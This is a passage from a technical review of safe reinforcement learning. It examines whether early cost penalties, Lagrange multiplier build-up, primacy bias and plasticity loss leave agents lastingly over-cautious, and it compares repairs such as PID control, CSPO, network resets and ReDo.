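The main weakness of the hand experiment is that a lower cost limit, such as 0.01, puts the hand under more pressure throughout training, not only at the start. Mani and colleagues did not test introducing the same limit later in training, so their results cannot show that the timing of the penalties mattered.

Another explanation is CPO's recovery step. When the policy is over the cost limit and no small change can bring it back under, CPO reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a tiny example how this can keep an agent from ever reaching the best policy. The agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, where it collects a reward. There it chooses between a safe action and one that can incur a cost. The best policy always enters and then always acts safely, so it incurs no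 cost and earns a return of γ, the discounted value of a reward of 1.

An agent that starts with some chance of every action can cut its cost by acting safely in the second state or by going there less often. Under a limit of zero, CPO never raises the probability of entering, because as long as the unsafe action has any probability, entering more often adds to the cost. The agent's return therefore never exceeds

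γ × (its initial probability of entering)

and an agent that begins with a 50% chance of entering can earn at most half of the best return. This agent does not misjudge any danger, because its updates use the exact rewards and costs. A clumsy robot hand might be in a similar position, since it can reduce its drops by learning to grip better or by no longer turning the pen.

Wagner and colleagues also trained CPO with a limit of zero on seven simulated robot tasks, and its average reward was negative on five of them. On a task where a car earns reward for driving in a circle, CPO earned 0.96, while their own algorithm earned 7.5. Both completed 99% of episodes without a violation, so CPO was clearly too cautious there. Most of its updates were at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. The new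 algorithm requires each update to achieve only 75% of the greatest possible reduction in cost, which leaves room to improve the reward. On a hopping robot, however, CPO earned about as much as the new algorithm.

Early failures still matter under this explanation, because an unskilled agent breaks the limit often and so triggers the recovery steps. But if recovery steps froze the hand, the designers should change the update rule, and a better estimate of danger might not help much. Logging how many of the hand's updates were recovery steps would be an easy first check.

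A more recent experiment with robot hands has the same ambiguity. *OmniPiano* (2026) describes four simulated hands that learned to play the piano under limits on the power their motors could use. With CPO, the two strictest limits led to lower rewards and less accurate playing than the two loosest. With another constrained algorithm, CUP, accuracy was lowest under the loosest limit. Playing the piano takes power, so a strict limit may rule out good playing. As on the pen task, each limit also applied throughout training.

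Zhang and Guo (2025) come closest to testing timing in *Safety Modulation*. They trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards. In one version, the cost limit was 25 throughout. In the other, it started at 50 and fell steadily to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. Both versions had the same limit for the remaining 8.5 million steps, so any lasting difference must come from the early period.

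On the easier of two tasks, the agents with the fixed limit earned much less reward early in training. On the harder task, which had more hazards, they earned significantly less and varied more from run to run. This result is close to the evidence needed to show lock-in, although there were only three runs per version. Zhang and Guo had predicted it, reasoning that an agent might settle in a safe region before it had explored enough.

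Their second reason for relaxing the limit was that the algorithm predicts costs poorly early in training. It multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the predicted total cost of the episode. The weight is close to 1 until the prediction nears the limit, then falls to 0 at the limit, to about −2 when the prediction is one unit over, and to about −26 when it is three units over. Early in training, an agent with a strict limit can therefore lose its reward because of failures that were never going to happen. These false predictions may have done as much harm as real failures. The fixed limit also affected rewards far more than costs, so the agents trained with it do not seem to have avoided hazards much more than the others.

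A cleaner experiment would vary when a strict period occurs in training. One group of hands could train under a limit of 0.01 for the first tenth of training and 0.1 afterward. A second group could have the same strict period halfway through, and a third could have a limit of 0.1 throughout. If early penalties lock in caution, the first group should still be far behind the third at the end, while the second should have caught up or never fallen far behind. If severity matters rather than timing, the first two groups should either both recover once the limit loosens or both stay cautious.

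The main question about the island agent is whether it lacked data or had a network that could not use them. In the hidden-path experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues, the error of the network that estimated the agents' returns fell almost to zero while they stayed in the safe cells, so that network had fitted its data. Researchers could measure the same error in the island agent and add a successful agent's episodes to its replay buffer. If the island agent then began to reach the goal, it had lacked data. If it still failed, but a new network trained on the same buffer succeeded, the old network was unable to use the data.

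## A penalty weight that rises with early violations

Early failures can also have a lasting effect outside the agent's network and its data. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms keep a penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, which they raise whenever the agent exceeds its cost limit and lower whenever it stays below. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the five algorithms in the traffic experiments, works this way. An agent that often exceeds its limit early in training will therefore face a heavy penalty for some time after it has learned to be safe.

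### How the weight builds up

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost per episode, J_C, with the limit d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. The algorithm then updates the policy using a combined score for each action:

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

A_R is the action's reward advantage, or how much more reward it brings than the policy's average action in the same state, and A_C is the equivalent for cost. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide by 1 + λ because a large multiplier would otherwise change the policy too much in one update. Reward therefore gets 1/(1 + λ) of the total weight, and cost gets the rest.

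Suppose d = 25 and η = 0.05, and an untrained agent has an average cost of 65 for its first 20 updates. Each update adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 to λ, so λ reaches 40 and the reward's share falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%. If the agent then becomes very careful and its cost drops to 5, each update subtracts only 0.05 × 20 = 1. λ takes 40 updates to return to 0, so the agent is over-cautious for twice as long as it was unsafe. The reward's share recovers mostly at the end. It is still below 10% after 30 of those updates and reaches 50% only after 39.

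In practice, λ may not have to fall all the way to 0. If a weight of 5 is enough to hold the agent at its limit, the over-caution ends after about 35 updates. The size of the limit matters more. Costs are never negative, so the agent can be at most d below its limit. A strict limit therefore makes λ fall very slowly, and a limit of 0 prevents it from falling. With a limit of 1, the same 20 unsafe updates raise λ to 64, and even an agent with no further costs needs 1,280 updates to bring it back to 0.

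### Swings in both directions

λ rises for as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the agent becomes safe. It then falls until the agent breaks the limit again. Stooke and colleagues describe this motion with the equation of a damped spring, which they take from earlier work by Platt and Barr:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0

Here x is the policy's parameters, g(x) is the cost minus the limit, and α is the multiplier's learning rate. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, while A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy overshoots the limit in both directions.

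Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most environments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, also reports strong oscillation for PPO-Lagrangian over 10 million training steps. It attributes this to the difficulty of choosing a good starting value and learning rate for λ.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) timed part of the cycle on the newer Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 and epochs of 20,000 steps. Once PPO-Lagrangian had exceeded the limit, it took an average of 7.1 epochs to get back under it on PointGoal, where a simple robot steers around hazards to a goal. On HalfCheetah, where a running robot must keep its speed down, it took 26.3 epochs. The paper did not measure how long the agents then stayed too cautious.

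Oscillation is evidence against lock-in, because an agent that keeps returning to its limit and breaking it has not become permanently cautious, even if it gets less reward than it could for much of its training.

### Making the penalty respond sooner

The plain update is what engineers call integral control, because λ is a running total of past violations. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. The full rule, known as PID control, is

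λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

where I is the running total of J_C − d, which the algorithm never lets fall below 0, and the three K's set the strength of each term.

With K_I = 0.05, K_P = 1 and no derivative term, λ in the worked example jumps to 42 at the first violation, compared with 2 under the plain rule. After 20 unsafe updates it reaches 80. When the cost then drops to 5, λ falls to 19 at once and reaches 0 after 20 updates instead of 40. The early jump would probably also shorten the unsafe period, so the integral term would build up less.

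Stooke and colleagues tested proportional control on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons among hazards. It damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, and the robot still earned good rewards. Raising the plain rule's learning rate to 0.1 also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the returns because the cost's share of the weight jumped between its extremes and the agent could not work steadily on earning reward.

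Later results for PID control are mixed. OmniSafe found that it markedly reduced the worst violations, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from a plain Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends PID control with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain rule and PID control are both special cases of this controller.

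Belouadah and colleagues took a different approach in their algorithm, CSPO. While the agent is over its limit, CSPO adds a temporary amount to the multiplier:

λ_eff = λ + α max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

Here g is again the cost minus the limit, α is a setting between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction is smaller where a slight change in the policy would change the cost a lot, which helps prevent overshooting. It disappears as soon as the agent is back within its limit, so no built-up penalty remains. CSPO returned to safety in 3.1 epochs on PointGoal and 8.2 on HalfCheetah, less than half the time PPO-Lagrangian needed.

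Whether it also avoids over-caution depends on the task. The table shows average returns near the end of training, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |

On HalfCheetah, CSPO's cost was only 15.5 against a limit of 25, and it earned much less reward than PID control, which also stayed within the limit. CSPO was therefore over-conservative, since a better policy was permitted. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CSPO stayed even further below the limit but still earned the most reward of the three methods, so a low cost is not enough to show that an agent is too careful. On PointGoal, PID control's cost was right at the limit, so it did badly for some reason other than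 avoiding hazards.

A penalty can also depend on the present cost alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier that grows as the agent approaches its limit. It acts like a multiplier of

1 / (τ(d − J_C))

up to a maximum of τ, a fixed setting. If τ is 10, the weight is 10 while the agent is over its limit and 0.005 once its cost is 20 below. Early violations leave no trace in this weight. The drawback is that the barrier also penalizes policies that come close to the limit without breaking it, so the agent may give up some reward that the limit would have allowed.

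### A separate weight for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, so failures in one place raise the weight everywhere. Some algorithms train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that using such a network can make the oscillation worse. Because the network generalises, a penalty that is too high in one state spreads to similar states, including safe ones near a hazard.

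Their algorithm, ALaM, changes two things. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multipliers are still catching up. It also calculates a target for each state's multiplier,

target λ(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the expected future cost from state x and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. The network then learns to match these targets, much as it would in supervised learning. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with the usual gradient update, training oscillated more.

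ALaM achieved the best overall balance of return and cost in a comparison with seven other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. On the harder tasks, PID control and an ordinary multiplier network became too conservative and earned lower returns. Maps of the multipliers suggest one reason. At high speeds, the ordinary network rated almost the whole area as dangerous, while ALaM's network still distinguished hazards from safe areas. The island agent's estimates had a similar fault, because they were low for every cell.

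These targets could never fall under a strict limit, because F(x) is never negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed an expected future cost of 0.1 in each state to prevent overly cautious policies.

### When the weight cannot fall

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) includes a test with a cost limit of zero. In Car-Racing, a simulated car learns to drive from images and incurs a cost whenever its wheels skid. PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in about 101 of its first 200 episodes and in none of the next 800. Its return was −3.2 after both 200 and 1,000 episodes, lower than the 3.9 of a car that acted at random. FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, reached a return of 23.4 with an average cost of 0.8.

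This looks a lot like lock-in. The car stopped failing early in training, then trained for four times as long without improving. Under the standard update, its multiplier could not have fallen during that time. However, FOCOPS did not quite meet the limit either, so the experiment does not show how much reward a car can earn without ever skidding. It also has no comparison group with fewer early violations.

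Among policies that never skid, the one with the highest reward remains the best however large λ becomes, so a high multiplier does not by itself make inaction the best policy here. But it does make the best policy hard to find. If λ is 100, reward carries only 1% of the weight, and small errors in the estimated cost of an action can easily outweigh it.

Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, CAP, supports this explanation. CAP learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. It raises the predicted cost of each action by κu, where u measures how uncertain the model is, and it adjusts the weight κ after each episode:

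κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_C − d))

With a limit of 0, κ cannot fall either, yet CAP earned a reward of 21.7 on Car-Racing at an average cost of 0.4. The difference may be that CAP's planner scores reward and cost separately. If it finds enough plans that it predicts to be safe, it chooses among them by reward alone, however high the penalty is. The uncertainty u can also shrink as the model improves, even if κ does not fall.

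A fixed κ can still stop the agent from learning. When Ma and colleagues held it at 10, CAP did not learn to earn reward on either Car-Racing or HalfCheetah. This is a version of the hot stove effect, because the uncertainty penalty leads the agent to avoid the actions for which more data would most improve its model. Weights of 0 and 0.1 instead led to many violations.

The adaptive weight did better than any fixed one. On HalfCheetah, the agent using it reached a return of 1,456 within 100,000 steps, with fewer than two violating episodes on average. PPO-Lagrangian needed a million steps to reach 1,437 and had 108 such episodes. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, the adaptive weight gave close to the best possible return with no violations, while fixed positive weights gave lower returns and still led to violations in some worlds.

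### Whether caution outlasts the weight

With a limit above zero, λ falls once the agent is safe, so the caution it causes should pass. But the caution could last after λ falls, for two reasons. While λ is high, the policy may make bold actions so rare that their updates become tiny, as happens to a softmax policy with two options. Or the critic, the network that predicts future costs, may keep the high predictions it formed when the agent was clumsy because it lacks new data. Researchers could check for both by setting λ to 0 in an over-cautious agent. If the agent quickly became bolder, λ had been causing its caution.

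Belouadah and colleagues ran a similar test at the start of training by varying the initial value of λ. CSPO agents that started between 0.001 and 0.05 reached similar returns, while those that started at 0.1 earned lower returns and persistently left part of their cost limit unused. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to the starting value, and high values often made it over-conservative.

The multiplier alone can hardly explain this. At CSPO's listed learning rate of 0.035, a single update with a cost 3 below the limit can lower λ by 0.1, and training lasted 500 epochs. Even at the start, a multiplier of 0.1 leaves reward with 91% of the weight. If the difference is more than chance, the policy or the critic must have preserved it, which would be closer to lock-in than anything in the oscillation results. An accumulated weight also can't explain CPO's motionless hand, because CPO recalculates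 its multipliers at every update.

But early strictness does not always do harm. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) begin with a strict cost limit and raise it to the intended one during training. Their method, Simmer, reverses Zhang and Guo's schedule, which began with a loose limit and tightened it. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that agents with lower limits had smaller bursts of cost, and they suggest that an agent that starts under a strict limit quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

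Simmer also includes in the agent's state how much of its limit remains in the current episode. If the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10, that number is 15 (ignoring discounting). The agent can then take a risky shortcut when the remaining limit allows it and avoid it otherwise. One version of Simmer adjusts the limit with a controller like the ones for λ. Another uses Q-learning to choose whether to lower, keep or raise the limit after each epoch, and the reward for raising it is largest when costs are well below the limit.

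Sootla and colleagues report that Simmer can make training safer and more stable, and can improve performance when the limit applies to the average cost. So agents that faced their strictest limit first were not generally stuck with excessive caution. But Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task at every limit in the schedule. A hand that cannot turn a pen at all under its starting limit would not meet that condition.

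## A network overtrained on its first hundred steps

Early training can damage an agent's network even without a penalty. This damage may be harder to undo than a high penalty weight, which can fall again once the agent behaves safely. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated such damage by making an agent train far too long on its first few experiences. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early data in a way that harms later learning.

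Their agent, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), has a policy network that chooses actions and two critic networks that estimate the actions' value. It learns from a replay buffer and normally makes one update per step. The task, quadruped-run, rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running. In what the researchers call heavy priming, the agent took 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on that experience, and then trained normally. After almost a million more steps, it had still not recovered. The researchers repeated the experiment with eleven different strengths of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, but none helped.

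Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train a practical agent this way. But ordinary agents also reuse their early data more than later data, and some reuse it heavily.

### How often an agent reuses each step

The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent makes for each step it takes in its environment. A higher ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, which is useful when steps are slow or expensive. But it also multiplies any existing imbalance between old and new data.

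Suppose the agent makes R updates per step, each on B samples drawn at random from everything it has stored. At step t the buffer holds t samples, so each one can expect RB/t uses during that step. For a sample collected at step i, the expected total by step T is roughly

RB × ln(T / i)

Over a million steps, the agent trains on a sample from step 100 about 9.2RB times and on one from step 500,000 about 0.7RB times, so the early sample has 13 times as much influence on training. Under heavy priming, the agent trains on each of the first 100 samples 1,000B times before it takes another step. That is more than 100 times the use a sample from step 100 would get in a million steps of normal training at R = 1.

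But the imbalance cannot be the only problem. DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images, also benefited from the remedy that Nikishin and colleagues propose, even though it stores only its latest 100,000 steps. Some of its tasks lasted two million steps, so its earliest samples were gone for most of training. Either those samples had left lasting damage in the network, or the damage came from something else.

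### A fresh network on the same data

An agent that performs badly can also collect bad data, so either the data or the network could be causing its failure. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent on quadruped-run with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings but untrained networks. The new agent's returns rose quickly and came close to the best possible. They concluded that the first agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

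Training a fresh network on the same buffer can help diagnose the failure. If the fresh network succeeds, the fault is in the old network. If it fails too, the data may be too narrow.

A new agent's failure to learn from the old buffer is weaker evidence than its success, because narrow data and a damaged network can occur together. To check whether the old network is also damaged, researchers can train it on a successful agent's data. The new agent in this experiment succeeded, but it also kept collecting its own data. The old buffer gave it a good start but may not have been enough by itself. The researchers also did not report this test for the heavily primed agent, whose buffer might have given a different result.

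Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this experiment in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained a DQN agent on an Atari game at four times the usual replay ratio, then trained both its network and a fresh one to imitate the network of a successful agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the used one got worse. Both had the same fixed target, so the difference must have come from the used network's earlier training.

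The buffer can also help show whether an agent never found a reward or found it and failed to learn from it. In one of Nikishin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to swing up a pole and received a reward only for getting it upright. A DrQ agent earned almost nothing, although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal, so it had found the reward but failed to learn from it. The penalised agents in Malegaonkar and colleagues' hidden-path experiment, by contrast, had no successes in their data for a fresh network to learn from.

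### Resetting the network and keeping the data

If the data are good and the network is not, the obvious repair is to replace the network. Nikishin and colleagues do this several times during training:

1. The agent trains as usual and stores its experience in the replay buffer.
2. At fixed intervals, the program gives the last few layers of the agent's networks new random weights. In small networks it can replace every layer.
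3. The program keeps the buffer, and normal training resumes immediately.

They tested resets on three agents. SPR played 26 Atari games in the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows only 100,000 steps per game. SAC and DrQ controlled simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On Atari, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches human play. The maximum score on the control tasks is 1,000.

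| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains range from 26% to 34%, but results varied by task. SPR's score more than doubled on the game Demon Attack, from 1,292 to 2,778, but fell on Battle Zone, from 10,874 to 8,821.

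These are each agent's best scores over several settings, including the replay ratio. For SAC, the effect of resets depended heavily on that ratio:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to have done more harm than good, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. An ordinary SAC agent therefore has little primacy bias to correct. Resets mainly help by letting an agent reuse its data heavily without the usual collapse.

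Resets depend on keeping the buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied it at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, agents often regained their earlier performance within a few thousand steps, though even a short relapse matters where failures have serious consequences. Resets worked equally well when they restored the agent's original starting weights, so the problem was not simply an unlucky set of starting weights. Conventional ways of preventing overfitting did not help in normal training. Plain SAC scored 501, compared with 412 with L2 regularisation and 219 with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

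### Values that grow without limit

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 samples and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. The primed critics were badly wrong even about the steps they had trained on, whereas a critic that has overfitted its early data should be accurate on those data and wrong elsewhere.

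With more priming, the critics' estimates rose drastically. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, not counting a bonus SAC adds for varied actions. Estimates that keep rising past this limit cannot accurately reflect the data.

Hussing and colleagues trace the growth to actions the agent has never tried. The critic's target for one action includes its own estimate for the next action, and that next action may not be in the buffer. If the estimate is too high, it raises the target, and the critic then raises its estimates further. The optimiser, Adam, probably makes this worse because its updates carry momentum from earlier ones. When the researchers kept the policy close to actions in the buffer during priming, the estimates still grew, but much less.

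Their repair changes one line of the critic's code:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

Here φ(s, a) is the list of features that the critic's hidden layers compute, and w is the weights of its last layer. Because the features are divided by their length, an estimate can never exceed the length of w. With this change, an agent given 100,000 priming updates began learning immediately afterward. In normal training on 15 control tasks, the modified agent with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as a standard agent with resets and 32 updates per step. Adding resets to the modified agent improved it further, so runaway values were not the only problem.

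Hussing and colleagues also found that primed agents could recover, given a long time and many samples. This differs from the result on quadruped-run, but the tasks and the number of samples also differed. Sometimes the estimates fell suddenly from very high to very low, and the critic's features lost much of their variety. Some agents recovered from that state, but others stayed stuck in it, as the agent on quadruped-run may have.

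The damage may not be limited to early training, either. In a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step, the critic's estimates diverged at arbitrary points in training. If heavy reuse of data can ruin a critic at any time, the first experiences are dangerous mainly because the agent has few others to balance them.

### What a network loses

Primacy bias is one form of a broader problem, plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it without reinforcement learning in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse, although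 the tasks had not become harder.

They found the same problem in a simulated ant that learned to walk with PPO, a common algorithm. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its environment had not changed. PPO trains only on recent experience, so a network can lose plasticity without repeatedly training on its first experiences.

Researchers commonly track three symptoms.

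**Dormant units.** A unit is dormant if it is much less active than the rest of its layer. Sokar and colleagues divide a unit's average activation by the average for its layer:

score = average |h| / layer average of |h|

With a threshold of 0.1, a unit that averages 0.04 in a layer that averages 0.5 has a score of 0.08 and counts as dormant. In the researchers' Atari agents, the share of dormant units rose during training, and it rose faster at higher replay ratios. The critic's changing targets seem to be the main cause. Dormancy fell when the researchers trained on a fixed dataset with fixed targets.

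**Effective rank** measures how many independent patterns a layer can produce. If a layer's 500 units always rise and fall together, the layer has a rank of 1 and passes very little information to the next layer. One version of the measure counts the patterns needed to account for 99% of the layer's output.

**Weight growth.** Weights tend to get larger during long training, and an update of a given size then changes them proportionally less.

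These symptoms are easier to measure than overfitting to early data, and the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shift towards using them as explanations. But a symptom may be harmless. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SAC agents with unusually wide critics and stopped any run whose values or losses exploded. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the agents kept learning at 16 updates per step and the researchers stopped no runs. On the walking robot Walker2d, they stopped 31 of 64 runs at only 4 updates per step.

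Early growth in the critic's estimates was a good predictor of which runs would later explode. When a run that exploded was compared with one that did not, the exploding run had the faster early growth 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on a four-legged robot. Dormancy predicted explosions no better than chance. It may still have hurt performance, because HalfCheetah agents with periodic resets finished ahead in all six paired runs.

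Researchers have not agreed on what causes the symptoms. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) points to curvature, meaning how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In a healthy network the loss curves in many directions, but late in a long series of tasks it was flat in all but a few. *SingularClip* (2026) reviews a related account in which training enters regions of weight space that it cannot easily leave. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is still unknown.

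### Milder repairs

A full reset throws away everything the network has learned, including what was useful. Several methods remove less.

Shrink-and-perturb pulls all the weights slightly towards zero and adds a little random noise. Shrinking keeps the weights small, and the noise makes units differ again after they have become alike.

ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, replaces only dormant units. At regular intervals, it gives each dormant unit new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training changes those output weights. On 17 Atari games with one update per step, DQN scored higher with ReDo than with resets or L2-style weight decay. Performance collapsed when the researchers recycled random or highly active units instead of dormant ones.

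Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, replaces units all the time but very slowly. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. The program replaces the units with the lowest u and protects each new one until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

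In that experiment, a classifier started with 5 kinds of image and was given 5 more at a time until there were 100. By the end, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Shrink-and-perturb reduced this gap, and continual backpropagation removed it. On the ant task, PPO with continual backpropagation and a little L2 regularisation kept improving for all 50 million steps.

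Other repairs do not reset the network's weights. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reduces the influence of old samples in the replay buffer and enlarges the network during training. It argues that resets alone do not remove primacy bias, and that resetting more often can make it worse because agents that do so usually also run at higher replay ratios. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) avoids resets by normalising the network's activations and weights.

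Normalisation has had mixed results, probably because it addresses a different problem from overtraining on early data. In Bu and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, there were no explosions with a normalised critic and 17 in 32 runs without one, but the agents with the normalised critic earned less reward. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse in their image tasks.

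### Overtraining in language models

Language models also become harder to teach after long training, though the effect is much smaller than in a primed robot. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned. The two smallest models began to learn Vietnamese more slowly right after the first round. The largest at first learned it faster with more training, but eventually it slowed down too. In general, the decline came later in larger models:

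T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of blocks of 5 billion words or word pieces before the decline begins. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long before declining. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion word pieces. Smaller models also declined when the researchers mixed all the languages together from the start, so the decline does not require abrupt changes in the data. None of the usual symptoms explained it. For example, the 12-million-parameter model had one of the worst declines, but its share of dormant units stopped rising early on.

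*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a similar problem in larger models and calls it catastrophic overtraining. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) finds it later in training, where models that had imitated worked examples for too long were hard to improve with reinforcement learning because even large gradients produced little useful change. It repairs them by blending the model with its earlier version and resetting selected neurons. A full reset is unattractive because a language model has no replay buffer from which to relearn everything quickly. In the continued-pretraining experiments of *FIRE* (2026), fully reset models did worse than models that had already lost plasticity.

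In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of primacy bias to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, treating the model's entire pretraining as its early experience. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy maths problems, hard ones or both, and counted how many test problems it could solve at least once in 128 tries. On an olympiad test, the original model solved 68.8% of the problems. Training on easy problems reduced this to 66.4%, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9%. With longer training on hard problems, the model solved more of those it had never solved before but forgot how to solve some easy ones.

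Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to the model's reliance on features from pretraining, which they show reinforcement learning hardly alters. But supervised training moved one of the same base models a long way from its starting point, so the network was clearly able to change. A simpler explanation is a weak gradient rather than a damaged network, since a model gets almost no reward from problems it almost never solves.

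### From a damaged network to a cautious agent

None of these experiments shows that a damaged agent is cautious. Quadruped-run has no penalty for falling, and Nikishin and colleagues measured only the primed agent's return, which would be low whether it stood still or thrashed about. Dohare and colleagues' ant was the opposite of cautious, since after 20 million steps it failed in every episode, whereas an over-cautious agent would have avoided failure.

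The critics' errors are also mostly the opposite of those that would cause caution. An agent avoids actions it underrates, but primed critics mostly overrate actions, especially those the agent has not tried. Hussing and colleagues sometimes saw estimates suddenly fall very low, which is the closest match to caution. They also describe a hopping task in which the repaired agent got stuck, apparently because of low estimates. As a precaution, SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates. With only one critic, the agent escaped and did better than an agent with full resets. However, this pessimism came from the algorithm's design, and using one critic helped in only a few tasks.

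Mani and colleagues propose that once early penalties have narrowed an agent's data, its network overfits to the mostly negative experiences in them. They give the motionless robot hand as an example. But CPO, which trained the hand, computes each update from the current policy's episodes and does not keep reusing data from the first drops. Its network could have lost plasticity in some other way, as PPO's did, but nobody has measured that.

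A priming experiment on the island could test the link. Three agents would start with the same 100 steps of experience, including several falls into the water. The first would make 100,000 updates on those steps with the penalties included. The second would make the same number of updates with the penalties set to zero, and the third would make no extra updates. All three would then train normally with the usual penalty. If only the first stayed near the start, neither the extra updates nor the early penalties alone would be enough to explain its caution.

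The researchers would still have to test whether the cautious agent's network was damaged. That agent's buffer would probably be too narrow for the fresh-network test, so they would have to train both the old network and a fresh one on data from an agent that had reached the goal. If only the fresh network learned to cross the island, the early penalties would have done lasting damage to the old network as well as narrowing the cautious agent's data.

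## Resetting agents when every failure is costly

A reset can repair a damaged network, but it also erases what the network has learned about real dangers. Until the agent relearns where the hazards are, it may repeat the failures that made it cautious. Repeating them is a serious problem for a robot or a car, though it hardly matters in an Atari game.

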